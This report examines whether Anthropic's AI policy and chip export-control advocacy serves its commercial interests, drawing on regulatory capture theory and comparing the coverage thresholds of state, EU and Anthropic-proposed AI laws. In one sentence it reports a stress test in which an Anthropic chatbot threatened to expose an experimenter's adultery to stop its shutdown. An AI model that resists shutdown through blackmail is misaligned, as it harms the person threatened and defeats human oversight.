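# Whether Anthropic's regulatory and export-control advocacy serves its commercial interests

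## The accusation and what Anthropic has asked governments to do

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 with AI safety as its stated focus. It asks governments to put new duties on the largest AI developers, itself included, and to keep the most advanced computer chips out of China. Its critics say these policies would hold back its competitors and are meant to. They call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public.

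The charge became a public quarrel on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

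Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had just published the text of a conference speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). Clark described current AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they grow more capable and that they have begun to help build their successors. He expressed a lot of fear but discussed little policy and named no bill. He urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, to monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and to publish what they know about systems that misbehave.

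Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed California's SB 53, a law on transparency and whistleblower protection for AI developers, only because Congress had made no progress on a national law. Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups would help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. Clark also said that nuclear power had suffered a restrictive reaction, and that openness now might spare AI the same.

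A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said harming startups made no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were customers, and they were among its most important. In his view, the real threat to American leadership was the sale of US chips to Chinese data centres. He added that Anthropic had given up significant short-term revenue by ending sales of its services to companies under Chinese control.

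The point about customers addresses only part of what Sacks alleged. Anthropic earns money from startups that build products on Claude, but not from those that train their own models to compete with it. A rule could in principle burden the second group without harming the first.

### Other versions of the charge

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers want, had made a similar accusation five months earlier. At the end of April 2025 Anthropic published a post supporting tighter chip export controls, the US rules that forbid or require a licence for the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The post claimed that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as Nolan (2025) reported in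 *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that national security "is bigger than the interest of any single company". Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the dispute, since the controls Anthropic wanted would reduce its sales abroad.

In a June 2025 guest essay for *The New York Times*, Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that Congress was considering. The essay described a stress test in which an Anthropic chatbot threatened to expose an experimenter's adultery unless he dropped his plan to shut it down. Amodei argued that voluntary disclosure by companies was not enough and that the White House and Congress should set a national transparency standard. Until they did, he argued, states should be free to pass their own laws, provided these were not "overly prescriptive or burdensome". The Senate later voted 99 to 1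 to strike the moratorium.

The libertarian magazine Reason responded with *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. It argued that scepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm asks for more regulation, and compared Amodei to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had done so in 2023. Such rules, it said, keep newcomers out of the market and protect the profits of established firms. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told the magazine that the stress test was "very contrived" and that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency, to audits and in some cases criminal penalties. Mittelsteadt nonetheless thought a national transparency law was "absolutely the way to go", and Amodei's essay had also put a national law first.

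By August 2026 Anthropic was far larger, and the accusation had grown too. On the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, by then out of the White House, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alleged strategy as frightening the government into rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply, which would remove AI startups and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the competition.

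Amodei replied on X but did not directly address the remark Baker had attributed to him. He wrote that whether regulation protects big companies or restrains them "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions for firms with low revenue or low spending on training. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing to train and run. He thought open-weight models only partly relieve this, since they need the computing too, and he wanted rules that left room for them while addressing their particular risks. Sacks still objected that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He said models would queue for approval while China, which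 had no such constraint, pulled ahead.

The accusers share the capture thesis, the claim that Anthropic's policy advocacy works, or is meant to work, to its commercial advantage by burdening its rivals. But they have different rivals in mind. Sacks speaks for American startups and open models, and Reason for any newcomer. Nvidia was defending its own right to sell chips, and with it the Chinese developers who would buy them. A policy could hurt one of these groups without affecting the others, so the thesis needs checking for each policy separately.

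### Anthropic's positions by date

Most of what Anthropic asks for concerns compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Developers train a large model on many thousands of specialised chips at once, and the model's scale is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations. Legislators find this measure useful because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A law can apply only to developers above a certain level of training compute, revenue or spending, called its coverage threshold. Export controls also restrict compute, by limiting who can buy the chips that supply it.

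Anthropic's main requests, in order:

- April 2025: It supported the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the Biden administration that was to put worldwide controls on cutting-edge AI chips from that May. It also asked for stricter enforcement against smugglers and shell companies.
- June and July 2025: Amodei's essay called for a federal transparency standard, and Anthropic then proposed a framework for one. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to a Trump administration strategy that it otherwise largely praised, Anthropic named strict export controls and transparency standards as the crucial next steps.
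- September 2025 to early 2026: It backed California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September, and afterwards two more state transparency laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.
- December 2025: Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee on *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).
- June 2026: It published the Advanced AI Framework, which would make independent testing compulsory for the most capable models and let the government block a dangerous release. Amodei endorsed two pending bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, MATCH and OVERWATCH, at the same time.
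- October 2026: Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

On its *Policy* page, Anthropic also asks for protection against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), well-funded government teams to test models, and faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. Faster permits would clearly help any company that builds data centres, but nobody has called that request regulatory capture.

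The June 2026 framework is much more demanding than the earlier proposals. Amodei explained the change in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous but unclear how, and that detailed rules risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real hazards. Transparency rules were meant as an interim step in which developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, giving legislators evidence they could later use to target stricter rules. Amodei thought the time for stricter rules had come with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

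The proposed regulation is now patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei acknowledged that even stricter measures might be needed at a later stage.

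This matters for the capture thesis because the two kinds of rule can affect competition differently. A duty to publish documents takes up staff time, while a power to stop a release could determine which companies have a product to sell. Whoever writes the tests and sets the threshold for taking them has some influence over the market.

### How the company earns money

Anthropic sells access to closed models. It keeps Claude's parameters private, and customers send requests over the internet and pay for what they use. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that these usage charges made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also earns money from subscriptions, but its plan does not include advertising. It sells mainly to businesses, and its growth in 2026 came largely from Claude Code, a programming tool. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports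 that about 250 customers each brought in $10 million or more over twelve months, and that the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year before, and $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026. At the end of October the company put its run rate at about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate is a projection that scales four weeks of usage charges and a month of subscriptions up to a year. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

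Compute accounted for more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of the year, and in the third quarter it helped push the company back to an operating loss, of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes that loss mainly to capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic is therefore signing long contracts and building its own dedicated infrastructure. Its purchase and lease commitments stood at $900.9 billion in November, about eleven times the run rate, and some of the contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Much of its revenue, however, comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment.

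A company in that position has to care what its competitors charge. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI and Google, though Google is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and resells its models. Anthropic also competes with cheaper models, many of them Chinese, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) listed alongside OpenAI among the reasons for slower growth. A good number of these are open-weight, so a business can download one, run it on its own machines or with whichever host is cheapest, and pay the developer nothing per request. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

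So the company has a commercial reason to welcome rules that make cheap rivals more expensive or scarcer. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave the mission as the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors may therefore support a law that lowers profits if they judge that it serves the mission, and shareholders would struggle to show that this breached the directors' duty. The legal form doesn't guarantee that directors will support such a law, and those who see no conflict between mission and profit can pursue both. Outside investors have little power to force either choice, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote through a single special share.

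### Benefit, motive and public good

People who argue about the capture thesis often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that the policies benefit Anthropic. The evidence for this claim comes from markets and legal texts, which show which companies a law covers, what it costs them, and who loses access to chips. Whether Anthropic's executives are sincere doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

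Another claim is that Anthropic advocates these policies because it benefits from them. Sacks makes this claim with the word "strategy", and Nvidia does with "manipulate". It is much harder to establish, since a company might well ask for the same law whether it believed its warnings or had invented them. Evidence that helps distinguish belief from profit as a motive includes actions that cost the company money and private documents that differ from its public statements. Amodei appeals to such evidence in his remark about lost Chinese revenue.

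The last is that the policies are bad for the public. Kahn, commenting on the exchange of August 2026, compared the situation to San Francisco's restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than a family business does, and the rules may reduce the number of restaurants somewhat. The city still has more than 3,000 of them, and Kahn thinks diners are better off with the rules. If AI is similar, a law could favour Anthropic and still deserve to pass. Anthropic might also be entirely sincere, gain nothing, and still be asking for a law that slows useful work and prevents no harm.

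## What regulatory capture means and what each explanation predicts

### Regulation that industries seek

Much of the theory behind the charge against Anthropic comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler's article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then shapes the rules for its own benefit. The common views at the time were that governments regulated to protect the public, or that politics was too erratic to explain.

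Unlike a company, the state can compel people. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use this power: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. Subsidies would attract new firms to share them. He thought this explained why American oil refiners had import quotas instead of cash subsidies. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that it will often also get rules that slow the growth of new firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

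Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits. Every American state had them by the early 1930s, and railways had used state regulation to fight new competition from trucks. Comparing 48 states, he found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were good. The first two results fit a contest between interest groups. Stigler recognised that the third also fits a government protecting weak roads from damage.

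Stigler's article complicates Amodei's main reply to Sacks, that the laws Anthropic supports exempt small companies. Stigler expected small firms to do better in politics than in the market, because legislators take account of their political strength. Under the 1959 oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. So a law can exempt small firms and still be one that the industry wanted.

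Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Others think he claimed too much. An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, lists the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, offers a less absolute version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thinks a regulation can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. American drug approval, for instance, imposes costs that established companies bear more easily than small innovators.

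### When a firm gains from a rule that binds it too

An airline licence kept newcomers out and cost the existing airlines little. The rules Anthropic supports would bind Anthropic too, so they would serve its commercial interests only if it gained despite its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, sets out when this can happen.

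A company can try to ruin a competitor by cutting prices, but it loses money doing so and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs avoids that problem. A rival with higher costs sells less immediately, even if it stays in business, and the company can then raise its own price or take some of the rival's customers. Salop and Scheffman count government regulation among the ways to do this, and note that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

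In the simplest case prices stay the same and some customers switch. The firm gains if:

profit margin × sales diverted from rivals > its own compliance cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law costs a large AI developer $20 million a year, and that the developer makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. The developer needs $50 million a year in extra sales to break even. If the law leads customers who spend $100 million a year to switch from a rival to this developer, it earns an extra $40 million and ends up $20 million ahead. If only $30 million of sales move, it earns an extra $12 million and ends up $8 million behind.

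Sales could also move the other way. If the law exempts smaller rivals, and $30 million of the developer's sales go to them because they can release products sooner, the developer loses $12 million of profit on top of the $20 million in compliance costs. The capture thesis therefore holds only if the law covers rivals whose customers would turn to Claude, though it may not take many such customers. In this example the break-even point is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the real compliance cost could be far from $20 million.

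Salop and Scheffman's own model lets prices change. A dominant firm sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors accepts it and produces until the cost of one more unit, called marginal cost, equals that price. When a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the fringe supplies less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its own average cost per unit:

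ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η)) > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost, ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and the elasticity η measures how strongly the fringe expands. Using invented values again, suppose σ is one half, ε is 1 and η is 2. The divisor is then 2, so a rule that adds 4 cents to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by 2 cents. The dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than 2 cents.

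Writing a safety plan costs the same whether a model answers a million requests or a billion, so it raises a developer's average cost but not its marginal cost, the cost of one more request. In this economic model, such a fixed cost does not affect prices unless it is high enough to drive some firms out or keep others from entering. Hviid and Olczak study fixed costs in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, noting that earlier theory concentrated on variable ones. A duty to publish documents would therefore help Anthropic mainly by discouraging companies from becoming frontier developers, those that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A power to delay releases could also reduce existing rivals' sales during the delay.

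Rivals can also gain from such rules. Salop and Scheffman show that if entry is difficult and buyers have few alternatives, a rule that raises every firm's costs can raise the whole industry's profits. OpenAI and Google might then gain from the same law as Anthropic, so their support for it would not count against the capture thesis. Some rules also raise demand, and consumers may then be better off even at a higher price. If the law made businesses trust AI and buy more of it, Anthropic could profit without harming anyone.

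### Effect, motive and proof

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the best-known account of how profit and principle combine to support regulation. While working in government, Yandle was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared losing them. He compared this to the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. He thought such arrangements work best when they address a widespread public concern.

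In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". In the theory, the bootleggers who support a regulation for profit and the Baptists who support it on moral grounds are different people. A company that warns of catastrophe and also sells AI could be both, and the theory gives no way to tell which motive drives its advocacy.

Stigler's answer to this was to infer a law's purpose from its effects. The Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider that far too casual. They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. Carpenter and Moss define capture as the process or result by which regulation consistently moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action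 of the industry itself".

On this definition, a person who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could show to be wrong. They must then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss say that neither a benefit nor a motive is enough. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline entry the closest American case, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's causal role elusive.

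Their standard also affects how to read private documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways, because the new commission could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, an Anthropic executive's private remark about the advantages of a law would be good evidence of motive, but it would not show that the law had those effects. A match between a law and what Anthropic wanted would not be enough to show capture either. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, points out that the public's interest and an industry's may coincide.

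Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when lobbying makes a regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. One of their examples is preemption (federal law overriding state law on the same subject), which federal regulators used to free national banks from state mortgage laws. An AI company's lobbying against regulation can therefore be a form of capture too.

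Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that researchers could infer the public interest from the laws Congress has passed and look for departures from them. This method is less helpful with Anthropic, because much of what it wants is new legislation, with no earlier statute to compare it with. Anyone who says the proposals harm the public has to argue that directly from the risks and costs of AI.

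Sacks has separated effect from motive. In October 2025 he alleged a deliberate strategy. On the *All-In* podcast of 27 March 2026 he objected to what he called a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. According to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America, he conceded that Anthropic might have been motivated by ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors. He said it was still a form of regulatory capture, because it helped big companies and created barriers that new entrants could not overcome.

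By Carpenter and Moss's definition this isn't capture, since the intent is missing. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), use a looser definition that might fit, in which capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Sacks would still have to show that the public loses, and calling the regime "excessively heavy-handed" only asserts this. Carpenter and Moss also mention that activists could capture regulation because they value something, such as safety, more than the public does. If Anthropic's motive is ideological, that would be the more accurate accusation. It would depend on how much safety the public wants, and Anthropic's sales would be irrelevant.

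### Research on how AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States. The researchers contacted nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and remedies that policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. The researchers cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments from 2023, as an example of agenda-setting because such commitments can become the starting point for regulation.

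Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had no reason to build barriers to competition because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That may have been reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer applies to Anthropic. The other said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. This argument is stronger, at least for paperwork requirements, because a company that can afford the training can afford the paperwork. It applies less to a rule that could delay or block a release.

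Most of the experts interviewed did not think American AI policy was already captured. The counts show which methods they considered important but don't measure how much influence each method had. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some of their answers.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) studies news coverage instead. It sets out 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and counts 249 instances of them in 100 articles, each coded by two people. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles for their relevance to capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, which appeared in 15.

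The coding required a lot of judgement. At first the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their Reuters sample ends in March 2025, months before Anthropic backed its first state transparency law. The two studies suggest that AI companies mostly use their influence to get less regulation. A company that asks for more regulation is unusual, and if it is engaged in capture, it is the kind Stigler described.

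### Five explanations of the advocacy

Sacks originally explained Anthropic's advocacy as commercial strategy, meaning that Anthropic chooses policies for their effect on its competitors. Anthropic could believe its own warnings and still pick the remedy that hurts rivals most. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a milder form, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law. The company then has little more to spend, while its competitors must pay to reach the same standard.

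Anthropic attributes its advocacy to sincere concern about catastrophic risk. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, an investor, publicly defended the company after Sacks's first attack. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill millions of people has good reason to want competitors regulated, because a disaster would be just as bad if a competitor caused it. So a proposal's burden on rivals isn't evidence that the concern is insincere.

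A belief that the United States must stay ahead of China would explain Anthropic's support for export controls well, but its support for domestic laws less well. Experts in Wei's study said that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make America lose the race with China. Someone who cared only about that race would want American developers to move fast, and would accept new legal requirements mainly where they stop China from stealing models.

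Supporting regulation might also improve Anthropic's reputation. Businesses that worry about the risks of AI may prefer a supplier that takes them seriously, and researchers may prefer to work for one. This motive is commercial too, but it doesn't depend on harming rivals. Anthropic would benefit from supporting a law even if it never passed. Wei and colleagues note that many AI companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, as we would expect if they were concerned about their reputations.

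The last explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome arguments more critically than welcome ones. When several policies might reduce a risk, Anthropic's executives could be most easily convinced by those that suit the company and still believe everything they say. They would probably not notice this happening.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Coverage thresholds | Costly choices | Similar firms | Change over time |
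|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial strategy | Catch the rivals that threaten Anthropic and spare its customers | Only costs it expects to recover | Firms with the same business want the same rules | Requests follow market position |
| Concern about catastrophe | Follow how dangerous a model is, whatever the developer's size | Some losses with no expected return | Positions follow leaders' beliefs about risk | Requests follow evidence of danger |
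| US primacy over China | Light for American developers, strict on chips and theft | Gives up Chinese sales but resists delays at home | American firms that share the belief back controls even if they lose sales | Requests follow the size of the American lead |
| Reputation | Matter little if the law is popular | Mostly costs that customers and staff can see | Firms courting the same customers and staff take similar positions | Requests follow opinion among customers and staff |
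| Motivated reasoning | Follow danger where evidence is clear, and convenience where it is not | Accepts clear duties but finds reasons to avoid doubtful ones | Firms with different interests sincerely disagree about the same evidence | Positions drift towards interest as the business grows |

The predictions are easiest to tell apart where safety and profit conflict. Concern about catastrophe implies that the law should cover a company that trains an extremely capable model even if it has little revenue, so an exemption based on revenue, like the one Anthropic proposed for SB 53, doesn't follow from safety alone. But the exemption also contradicts a plan to drive out startups. It could be a concession to get the law passed, which someone with any of these motives might make.

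Motivated reasoning is the hardest explanation to refute, because it predicts a mixture of principled and convenient positions. Its distinctive sign would be a bias across many uncertain questions, since one convenient conclusion would not be enough evidence. It would be evidence of such a bias if Anthropic's conclusions favoured its own profits noticeably more often than the conclusions of well-informed people with no stake in the company.

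### Evidence that cannot separate the explanations

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone begins with even odds between sincere concern and commercial strategy. Anthropic then endorses a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans. If a sincere company and a strategic one would each do this with a probability of 80%, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the odds remain even. The endorsement gives nobody a reason to change their mind, although a critic would be right that a company bent on capture would do the same thing. Ten more observations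 of this kind would not change the odds either.

Suppose that a legislator adds a clause that would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic and do nothing for safety. A sincere company would have a 60% chance of publicly opposing it, and a strategic one a 20% chance. If the odds start even and Anthropic opposes the clause, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2, and the odds become three to one for sincerity. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, and the odds become two to one for strategy. Either outcome is stronger evidence than any number of endorsements that both explanations predict equally well.

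Anthropic's biggest change of position, from transparency rules to compulsory testing in June 2026, is closer to the first example. Amodei attributed it to growing danger, but the company had also grown enormously and could bear the cost of strict rules more easily than before. Both concern about danger and commercial strategy predict stricter requests at that point, so the change does little to show which explanation is right. A period in which the danger grew while Anthropic fell behind its competitors would be much more informative.

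Anthropic's endorsements of transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois are closer to one piece of evidence than three, since a company that supported the first would probably support the others for the same reason. Evidence against one explanation may also be consistent with several others. For example, giving up Chinese customers is less likely under a narrow commercial strategy than under sincere concern, but a belief in American primacy or a wish for a good reputation would predict it too.

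## Which companies the transparency laws and proposals cover

If Anthropic's advocacy is a commercial strategy, the thresholds should cover its competitors and exempt its customers. Readers can check this against the texts of the laws and proposals, which define the companies they apply to. The texts can't show what compliance costs a company or why Anthropic wanted them to become law.

### The laws and the two proposals

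The three state laws that Anthropic backed now use the same thresholds. The oldest, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP or has started a training run intended to use that much. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

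Every frontier developer has some duties in California, whatever its revenue. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

A large developer must also publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The developer must summarise its risk assessments with each new release and regularly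 send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Under the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, a developer counted as large once it had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. That version also covered models made by distillation if their compute cost more than $5 million. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced these thresholds with California's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

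The amended law is still stricter than California's in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement identifying their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. This is more like registration than the "DMV for AI" that Sacks objects to, because the regulator has no stated power to refuse a complete filing.

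Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which no earlier American law required, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and followed its own framework, but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A large developer would therefore find it hard to avoid these laws by leaving those states.

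The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains that under guidelines from the Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, a model is treated as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to test it and reduce its risks. The Commission can also place a model in this category for other reasons, such as its number of users or its autonomy, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

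Anthropic's first proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), was vaguer about scope. The company wanted some combination of thresholds for compute, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and invited startups to suggest figures. Its examples were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development.

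| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million gross revenue, with affiliates, for the full duties | Safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports in 15 days; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Mostly as California, but incident reports in 72 hours, a filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only |
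| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Mostly as New York, with a yearly filing, whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models; over 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | Documentation; above the higher line, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
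| Anthropic, July 2025 | Proposed without a figure | Examples: $100 million revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Safety framework; report on each new model; no false statements about compliance | No figure |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion AI research spending | Safety framework; risk reports every six months; independent evaluation; security programme; incident reports in 15 days; possible government power to stop releases | No fixed maximum; rises with worldwide revenue and repeated violations |

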